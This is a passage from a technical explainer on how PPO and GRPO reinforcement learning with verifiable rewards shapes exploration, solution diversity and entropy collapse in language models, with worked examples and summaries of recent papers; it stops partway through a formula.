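# Exploration and exploitation when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO

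## How a verifier's feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one pass or fail, and a training algorithm makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

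When reinforcement learning was first used to train language models, people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the later shift to rewards computed by a fixed function. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned through reinforcement learning alone to write out its reasoning, and open training recipes such as Tulu 3 standardized reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

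Any system that learns by trial and error has to divide its trials between exploitation, which means repeating what has worked, and exploration, which means trying something that might work better. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* that too much exploration slows learning, while too little can leave the system with a strategy that beats similar strategies but is not the best available. In RLVR, the model's own probabilities determine how much it explores and exploits, and every round of training changes those probabilities.

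### Tokens, attempts and the verifier

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over next tokens, and hence over whole answers, is called the policy. An attempt is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including its reasoning, and is often called a "rollout" in the literature.

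The verifier gives each attempt a numerical score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes typical designs. For mathematics, a program cleans up the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using a symbolic algebra library, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For code, the verifier runs test cases. The Olmo team tried both an all-or-nothing score and a score equal to the share of tests passed. Neither verifier grades the reasoning behind the answer.

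*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the expected reward is the model's probability of passing, averaged over the training problems.

Generating attempts takes a lot of computation. The Olmo 3 reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much computation as the training updates for the 32-billion-parameter model and about fourteen times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. The number of attempts per problem is therefore one of the larger decisions in planning how much computation to use.

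### The policy gradient

A model's probabilities depend on billions of adjustable parameters. For any token that the model has produced, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge all those parameters so that the token becomes more likely in the same context. That direction is the gradient of the token's log-probability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the whole family of policy-gradient methods to one line:

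change in parameters ∝ A × gradient of log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the policy and A is a score for how good the token was. The update makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the further A is from zero, the larger the update. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the update for an attempt is the sum of the updates for its tokens.

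Training algorithms subtract the expected score from the verifier's 1 or 0. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an attempt did than expected. If the raw score were used instead, failed attempts would contribute nothing to the update, and a pass on a problem the model always solves would be reinforced as strongly as a pass on one it almost never solves. Subtracting the expected score as a baseline also makes the updates less noisy.

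The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. These may include tokens that were in none of the attempts the verifier checked.

### PPO: a limit on each update and a second model

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developing it for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to make several updates from each batch of experience, since collecting experience takes a lot of time and computation. With the plain policy gradient, repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy far too much.

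Their remedy compares each action's probability now with its probability at the time of sampling. For a language model the action is a token. Call the ratio of the new probability to the old one r. PPO then maximizes, for each token,

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range and ε is a small number, 0.2 in the original work. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model produced it. If its advantage is positive, the objective offers nothing for raising the probability above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it offers nothing for pushing the probability below 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. When a token with a positive advantage has slipped to 0.07, the full gradient still applies and pulls it back up.

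Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on updates.

Clipping limits how fast a token's probability changes but not how far it can eventually move, because each new batch of attempts resets the old probabilities used for comparison. A token whose probability grows by 20% per batch can go from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 22 batches. At the first update after sampling, the old and new probabilities are the same, so every ratio equals 1 and, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, clipping has no effect on the gradient even though it is switched on.

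PPO computes the advantage with a value model, or critic, a second network that is usually about as large as the policy. The critic predicts from a partial attempt how likely the attempt is to pass. If the prediction is 0.4 before a reasoning step and 0.7 after it, the step's advantage is roughly +0.3. The usual formula, generalized advantage estimation, combines that change with the changes at later steps. PPO can therefore give different advantages to different tokens in one attempt, provided that the value model predicts well.

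### GRPO: comparing attempts with each other

That condition is hard to meet for language models. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the value model uses a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports that dropping the value model cuts training memory and computation roughly in half.

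GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same problem and takes the group's average reward as the expected score:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the two methods as differing only in how they construct the advantage.

In a group of eight attempts where two pass, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The total upward push on the two passes equals the total downward push on the six fails.

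GRPO then gives that number to every token of the attempt. In a passing attempt of 3,000 tokens, each token gets +1.73, including those in any detour the model abandoned. The tokens of a failing attempt all get −0.58, even if the opening lines contain correct algebra.

The size of the advantage depends on how rare the result was. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each fail gets −0.38. If seven pass, each pass gets +0.38 and the one fail gets −2.65. GRPO in this form therefore gives the most weight to rare results, which suits exploration because a single success on a difficult problem gets the largest positive advantage possible for that group size. If all eight attempts fail, however, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

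The original experiment now looks dated in several respects. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. It made only one update per batch, so the clipping rule should have had no effect. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

### The KL penalty and the recipe today

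When developers first applied PPO and GRPO to language models, both algorithms also included a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike clipping, it limits the policy's total distance from the reference model. PPO for language models subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token, while *DeepSeekMath* put it directly into the objective with a coefficient of 0.04. With that coefficient, the penalty is about 0.03 for a token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference model gives 0.1.

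The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a clear purpose when the reward came from a learned model. Such a model makes mistakes, and a policy that is free to drift tends to learn outputs that the model wrongly scores too high. An exact-match check on an answer leaves less room for this, and many recent recipes have dropped the penalty, for varied reasons. The Olmo team removed it to allow freer updates and saw no loss of stability. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because a reference model would not fit into the memory of the two GPUs available. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of the baseline, following reports on large training runs. Dropping the penalty is therefore partly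 a matter of convenience and imitation, and not everyone does it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes training with a coefficient of 0.1, more than twice the original value.

The KL penalty both helps and hinders exploration. It helps preserve the variety of the starting model, but it also makes it harder for the policy to adopt anything to which the starting model gave a low probability. The penalty does not reliably prevent collapse either. In small-scale tests on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that training with neither the probability ratio nor clipping broke down within about 120 to 180 steps, and that a strong enough KL penalty prevented this. In a separate test, which tried only one KL coefficient, GRPO with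 the penalty, trained only on fresh attempts, still crashed to zero reward at around step 900.

Much of the revision to the rest of GRPO comes from DAPO, a widely copied variant from 2025. Its best-known change sets the upper clipping limit wider than the lower one, for example 0.28 against 0.2, so that a token with probability 0.10 may rise to 0.128 in one batch. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains that this is meant to slow the loss of variety during training. The Olmo 3 recipe adopts this change, discards groups in which every attempt got the same reward, and averages the objective over all tokens in the batch. The original GRPO averaged within each attempt first, so a token in a 2,000-token failure counted half as much as one in a 1,000-token failure.

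Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The Olmo team stopped because the division inflates the advantages on problems that are very hard or very easy for the model. Without it, the single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +0.875 instead of +2.65. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division adds stability. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing, and found that all three performed similarly. Their test is the largest discussed here, using an 8-billion-parameter model and thousands of GPU-hours per run, and it suggests that the choice matters less than the disagreement implies.

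The clipping rule may matter more. Alibaba's Qwen team found that GRPO became unstable in long training runs. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed computing the ratio for a whole answer, adjusted for its length, and clipping whole answers instead of single tokens. Qwen used this method, GSPO, for its Qwen3 models. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO and CISPO both reached a clearly higher final pass rate than DAPO's token-by-token clipping. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose ratio has grown large but still lets the token contribute to the update. GRPO is still used at the largest scale. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used it to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains, then merged them by training a single model to imitate them.

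### Policy entropy, pass@k and coverage

Researchers track exploration mainly with two quantities. Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution. At one position in the text it equals

H = −Σ p × log p

summed over every token in the vocabulary, with p the token's probability. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural-logarithm units). If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it falls to 0.056. Ten equally likely tokens give 2.30. A policy with an entropy near zero writes almost the same answer every time. Schulman and colleagues already allowed for an optional bonus in PPO's objective that pays the policy for keeping its entropy up, though they left it out when they compared clipping rules.

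Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@8 of about 8% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Evaluators do not know the true pass rate, so they draw n attempts, count the c that pass, and calculate the probability that a random choice of k from those n includes at least one pass: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the group of eight with two passes, this gives a pass@2 of 46%.

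Models with the same average pass rate can differ in ways that pass@k partly reveals. Suppose model A always solves five problems out of ten and never solves the other five, while model B solves each of the ten half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but model A's pass@10 is still 50%, while model B's is 99.9%. Model B also has far more to gain from RLVR, because all ten problems give it both passes and fails to learn from.

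Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a large number of attempts, and it means little unless that number is stated. Yue and colleagues point out that, given enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so they use feasible numbers such as 128 or 1,024. They also warn that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, despite faulty reasoning, and that more attempts make this more likely. This is less of a problem for programs, because guesswork almost never passes a full set of tests.

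### Why the model's own data creates the trade-off

PPO and GRPO train a model only on attempts produced by the current policy or a very recent version of it, without worked solutions. Suppose the model uses a particular method in 1% of its attempts at a problem. The method then appears at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, often enough for the verifier to reward an occasional success. If training on other methods reduces its share to 0.01%, it appears in about one group in 1,250. The verifier then almost never scores it, so the model has almost no chance to learn from it, even if it is better than the favoured method or the only one that works on some harder problem.

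Exploration is easier in the multi-armed bandit, the textbook model of exploration and exploitation. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and chooses which one to play next. The gambler can count the plays on each machine and return to a neglected one at any time, and standard bandit algorithms encourage this by adding a bonus for machines with few plays. A language model has too many possible answers to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, and GRPO keeps no count of which ones the model has produced. Neglect also compounds, because an answer that training has made improbable is less likely to be sampled again, whereas a gambler can play a slot machine just as easily after a thousand idle rounds.

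A language model does have one advantage over a learner in a simple bandit problem, where pulling one lever reveals nothing about the other machines. The model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so a success on one problem can make a similar approach more likely on others. This may let the model solve some problems on which none of its earlier answers passed.

"Exploration" in this literature can mean variety among the attempts at one problem or progress on problems that the model has never solved. Either can happen without the other. Eight attempts at a quadratic equation that the model could already solve might use factoring, completing the square and the standard formula, and all pass. Or a model might solve a problem it had failed a thousand times, and then solve it the same way every time. Variety does help with unsolved problems, because eight nearly identical attempts are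 little more likely to produce a first pass than one attempt is, but eight different approaches still score zero if they are all wrong.

Entropy and counts of distinct solutions measure variety. Coverage is the relevant measure for unsolved problems, though a list of those problems is better. Deng and colleagues record which problems have no pass after k attempts, since two models with the same coverage may fail on different ones. An increase in entropy alone is not evidence that a model now solves any problem it previously failed.

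## Why rewarding correct answers narrows the range of solutions

A verifier gives every correct answer the same score, but training does not raise their probabilities equally, because the update for an answer also depends on how often the policy already produces it. A correct answer that starts out more likely than the others tends to increase its lead. This happens even in a model with only three possible answers.

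### One training step on three answers

Suppose a policy gives answer A a probability of 0.3, answer B 0.1 and answer C 0.6, and only A and B are correct. Each answer has its own adjustable number, a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. This is the softmax rule, which language models also use for tokens. The expected score is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6 and C has one of −0.4. Averaged over all the attempts the policy might sample, the policy gradient changes each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage. One step of size 1 gives:

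| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| C (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

Both correct answers, A and B, become more likely. But the policy samples A three times as often as B, so A's logit rises three times as much, and the ratio of A's probability to B's increases from 3.0 to 3.4.

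Policy entropy rises in this step, from 0.90 to 0.96, because the most likely answer was wrong and lost probability to the other two. Entropy falls when training reinforces answers that were already more likely. The correct answers became less varied, with the entropy of the split between A and B falling from 0.56 to 0.54. Policy entropy can therefore rise during a training run while the model is losing correct solutions.

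### How one correct answer takes over

Once all the probability is on correct answers, every attempt scores 1. The expected score is also 1, so every advantage is zero and so is the exact update. This update would therefore leave any split between the correct solutions A and B unchanged, whether it is 75 to 25 or 99 to 1.

The split that the policy approaches depends on the path it takes. If the example continues in very small steps, A is 8 times as likely as B when the pass rate reaches 90%, 24 times at 99% and 74 times at 99.9%. Building on earlier work, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if one correct answer starts out more likely than any other, the exact updates eventually move all the probability to it. The paper also shows that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation follows the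 same path on average, but at a different speed.

Most of the narrowing in this example comes after most of the gain in accuracy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a similar point about real training runs. It classes most updates in standard RLVR as overtraining, meaning that they keep concentrating the policy without making more problems solvable. Pass@1 on held-out problems largely levelled off after the first few passes through the data, while success on the training problems kept climbing.

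Real training uses a handful of sampled attempts instead of the exact average, and the sampling noise can push the policy toward one answer even when the exact gradient favours none. Suppose REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, updates on one attempt at a time using the raw score of 1 or 0. If A has probability 0.75, B has 0.25, C has 0, and the step size is 0.1, drawing A raises A's logit relative to B's by 0.05, and drawing B lowers it by 0.15. These changes cancel on average, but nothing pulls the policy back to where it began. The probabilities drift randomly until one answer is rare. They then hardly move, because the policy seldom samples the rare answer and each further draw of the common one barely changes the logits.

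Under GRPO, the noise occurs only in groups that contain both passes and fails. At the starting probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, a group of eight attempts contains no B 43% of the time and no A only 6% of the time. When a mixed group has no B, the update raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that this narrowing occurs in a bandit with K equally good arms, which give a reward of 1, and one bad arm, which gives 0. With probability 1, the policy's probability of choosing a single good arm tends to 1 during training. The theorem assumes that each arm has its own logit, the step size is small enough, and there is no KL penalty. It covers REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

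The theorem does not give the number of steps this takes, and it does not account for the fact that a language model's answers share parameters. The printed proof also has a gap. It requires the odds against the leading answer to shrink on average at every step, but in the REINFORCE example above they grow by about 0.4%. Collapse is therefore better regarded as a strong tendency of these updates than as a certainty.

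### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the destination. Write q for the policy, p₀ for the starting model, r for the reward and β for the penalty's coefficient. The objective, summed over all answers y, is

Σ q(y) × [ r(y) − β log( q(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

Now define a target distribution

q\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( q\*(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and p₀ cancels:

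objective = β log Z − β × KL( q ‖ q\* )

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is q\*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof of a standard result.

With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities of A and B by e², or 7.4, and leaves C's unchanged. After rescaling, A has 0.62, B 0.21 and C 0.17. With β at 0.04, the value in the original GRPO work, C's probability falls to almost zero, and A and B end at 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio of A to B stays at 3 in both cases because answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, whatever β is. A policy that reached the optimum for β = 0.04 would pass almost every time and lose none of the variety among its correct answers.

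### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They call a policy multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they argue that the optimal policy is usually not multimodal, for two reasons.

Small differences in reward can have large effects. If two answers are equally likely at the start and one scores 0.1 more, then with β at 0.001 the optimal policy makes it about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Correct answers that earn equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. If one was a thousand times less likely than another, it remains so, and lowering β does not change this.

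Both observations are correct, but the first matters little for a pass-or-fail verifier, which gives all correct answers the same score. It would matter for code graded by the share of tests passed. The second describes a failure to widen the range of solutions, whereas "collapse" normally means losing variety that the starting model had. By GX-Chen and colleagues' own formula, maximizing the penalized objective does not require that loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

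GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of KL coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to print. The optimum of the training objective can explain those runs, but not the ones that settled on 2, because it never favors the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. The course of training must have helped produce that result.

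Their remedy is to give a slightly higher reward to correct answers to which the starting model assigns low probability. In the three-answer example, B's reward would rise from 1 to 1 + β log 3, just enough to give A and B equal probability at the optimum. In many of the runs with this change, the model printed 1 and 2 about equally often.

### Why correct answers disappear anyway

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated how a policy changes on the way to the optimum. Their toy policy chooses among 300 responses. Two sets of 20 responses represent two correct methods, and each set starts with about 48% of the probability. The other 260 responses are wrong. Each step samples a group of responses and applies a GRPO-style update.

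With exact averages, the two methods stay equally likely indefinitely. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, their probabilities drifted apart, generally further in the smaller groups, even though only random sampling distinguished them.

A second set of 900 runs tested whether a method that has fallen behind can recover. The KL coefficient was 0.01 or 0.05, and in some runs one method started with fewer responses than the other. Li and colleagues called a method under-sampled if a group would contain fewer than one example of it on average, meaning a probability below 12.5% for a group of eight. Within 1,000 steps, 92.4% of the runs had an under-sampled method. Only 2.6% of those methods rose back above the threshold in the next 200 updates, and the typical one's probability fell almost to zero.

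The KL penalty doesn't restore such a method because the penalty's effect weakens as the method's probability falls. Suppose training has lowered B's probability from 25% to 0.1% and raised A's to 99.9%. With β at 0.01 and a step size of 1, the penalty raises B's logit by about 0.00006 per step. The reward signal weakens in the same way. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to an answer's logit shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability. The optimum still has A and B at 3 to 1, but once the policy is far from that ratio, training barely moves it back.

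### Replaying answers that the policy has stopped producing

If the policy stops sampling a method, one solution is to train it on stored examples. Li and colleagues call their version targeted adaptive replay. Before training, they sample 128 attempts at each problem from the starting model, keep the correct ones, and select a few that are far apart according to a text-embedding model. During training, they compare each stored answer's current probability with its probability under the starting model. If the answer has become less likely on average, they add a supervised loss to make it more likely again. Each token's weight in that loss is the fraction of its original probability that it has lost, so a token that has gone from 0.4 to 0.1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one that has become more likely gets zero.

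They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with constant supervised replay | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| Adaptive replay | 24.9% | 46.9% |

Replaying stored answers only when the model is starting to lose them clearly works better than replaying them all the time, which lowered pass@1 by about three points. The advantage over plain GRPO is slight. Most of the 1.5-point gain in pass@8 comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the model trained with adaptive replay solved three more. The average gain on the other five sets is 0.3 points. However, Li and colleagues report that their method loses far fewer of the starting model's correct solutions, which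 was its main purpose.

d'Aliberti and colleagues got much larger effects from a simpler scheme. They built ModeBench, a set of tasks such as graph colouring and arithmetic puzzles in which the verifier also identifies which of several solutions an answer represents. Their method stores one example of each solution that the policy finds during training and rehearses all of them equally. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average pass@8 rose from 44% to 75%, and the chance that two correct answers differ rose from 0.4% to 38%. Giving ordinary training 50% more fresh attempts achieved neither. Keeping just one stored success per problem produced more than half of the gain in variety. Ordinary training had nearly stalled on some of these tasks, though: in the Python task only 1.5% of its updates had any signal to learn from. That left replay more room to help than it would have in a healthy run.

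A different form of KL penalty works on a similar principle. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own attempts. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it also penalizes the policy when it stops producing some of them. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with reverse KL left a model with one style of solution, while forward KL left it with several and improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, in cases where the model cannot represent the optimum exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the choice between the two matters much for models as flexible as language models. In Li and colleagues' tests on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the forward-KL method, DPH-RL, did slightly worse than plain GRPO.

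### Where in an answer the narrowing happens

Toy models treat an answer as a single choice, whereas a language model makes a sequence of hundreds or thousands of choices. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) asked which of these choices lose their variety. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 or 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li knew which ones a model never produced.

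The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined public checkpoints from a GRPO run. For each puzzle, they sampled 320 attempts and measured the share of possible solutions that appeared at least once.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, starting model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
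| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The share of solutions found fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both steps, the share still fell by half, so the drop was not only due to the model no longer solving harder puzzles. The 67% is measured from a peak that the model reached after early training had raised the share. The starting model found only 9.7% of the solutions, largely because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format.

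To find where the narrowing occurs, Zhou and Li took a fixed set of correct solutions and measured each token's probability early and late in training. In the PPO run, the probability of tokens before the first arithmetic operation fell by a factor of about 90 on average, while that of later tokens fell by a factor of only 1.3. In log-probability, the drop for the earlier tokens was 16 times the drop for the later ones in the PPO run, and 11 times in the GRPO run.

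The late model could still finish many of the solutions that it no longer began. Zhou and Li picked particular openings, each consisting of a first number and an operator, and checked how often the PPO model reached a correct solution through them. Without help, it did so in 1.8% of attempts. When they supplied the opening, for instance by starting the answer with "Let me try: 4 \*", it did so in 21.2%. The step-50 model reached 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at completing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them. For 28 openings that the late model no longer used in any of its 320 attempts, supplying the opening led to a correct solution 53% of the time.

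This fits the three-answer example, with openings in place of answers. Zhou and Li show that, in a simplified model, the update to an opening's logit equals its probability times the amount by which its success rate exceeds the average. An opening that the policy rarely chooses therefore gets little reinforcement, however high its success rate.

They also tried to recover the lost solutions without further training, using 100 of the puzzles with 64 attempts each. Asking the model for a different method barely helped. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.7% but lowered pass@1 from 27.8% to 26.4%. Blending the weights of some later layers (20 to 28) with those from step 50 worked better, raising the share to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. Dang and colleagues had earlier found that, after supervised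 training, averaging early and late versions of a model raised both pass@1 and pass@k.

The opening may matter less in other tasks than in Countdown, where only six to ten tokens of calculation follow it. The PPO run also sampled one attempt per puzzle at each step and had no KL penalty, both of which favour collapse. Zhou and Li tested Qwen2.5 models on six sets of ordinary mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion, while pass@64 barely changed.

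Olmo 3, also at 7 billion parameters, fared better under reinforcement learning. Its developers had first trained it on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, raised its pass@1 from 51% to 61% and its pass@64 from 78% to 83%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell by only about 10%. This stage used no KL penalty, which is one of the main conditions of the single-arm theorem, yet the model kept most of its variety.

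## Entropy: how it is measured, why it collapses and how it is controlled

Most training problems, unlike Countdown, have no complete list of solutions, so developers track policy entropy instead. They can compute it from probabilities the model already produces. Without countermeasures, entropy often falls close to zero early in training, which is called entropy collapse.

### What the average includes

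Policy entropy is an average over all positions in a batch of attempts, but it depends mostly on the minority of positions where the model is undecided, because the rest contribute almost nothing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it trained on school word problems. Before training, the model gave a single token a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions. After 360 steps, it did so at 86%.

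Entropy also differs between successful and failed attempts. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and five variants of it. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 cases, and the gap was statistically clear in 10 of them on problems that produced enough of both. A model's entropy will therefore tend to fall simply because it fails less often.

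The entropy of whole answers, as opposed to single tokens, splits exactly into three parts:

H(answers) = H(pass or fail) + pass rate × H(passing answers) + fail rate × H(failing answers)

For the policy that gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the wrong answer C a probability of 0.6, the total entropy is 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.90. Lower entropy can mean that outcomes have become more predictable, that mistakes have become rarer and more alike, or that the model has lost correct solutions. The total alone does not show which of these happened.

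### The covariance formula

A short calculation shows what makes entropy rise or fall. Write p for a token's probability and Δz for a small change in its logit. Under the softmax rule, the token's probability changes by approximately

Δp = p × (Δz − mean Δz)

where the mean weights each token by its probability. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, so to first order it changes by

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp × (log p + 1) = −Σ Δp × log p

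The 1 drops out because the probabilities still sum to one, which makes the changes Δp sum to zero. Substituting the first line into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p × (Δz − mean Δz) × log p = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Entropy changes by minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and its logit update. It falls when training raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. Since the sign of the update normally follows the sign of the advantage, there are four cases:

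| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the three-answer example the most likely answer was wrong, and the formula predicts that entropy rises by 0.08. It actually rose by 0.06. The two figures differ because the formula is an approximation that assumes small changes, and a step of size 1 is rather large. If the answer with probability 0.6 had been correct and the one with probability 0.3 wrong, the formula would predict a fall of 0.06, and the actual fall would be 0.07.

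Rewarding a rare answer raises entropy at first, but lowers it once training has made that answer the most likely one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage while they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy was falling fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's most likely answers were usually right.

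Yu and colleagues checked the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, using the logit changes that had actually occurred between them. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of the pairs, and its median error in the size of the change was 13%. The test confirms that the approximation is accurate over real training steps, but it does not show what caused the logits to change.

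### A law linking entropy to performance

Cui and colleagues also proposed that models predictably gain accuracy by losing entropy. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They compared GRPO with three related algorithms (RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME) and by default used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures had passed 90%.

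A single curve fitted the results of each model:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

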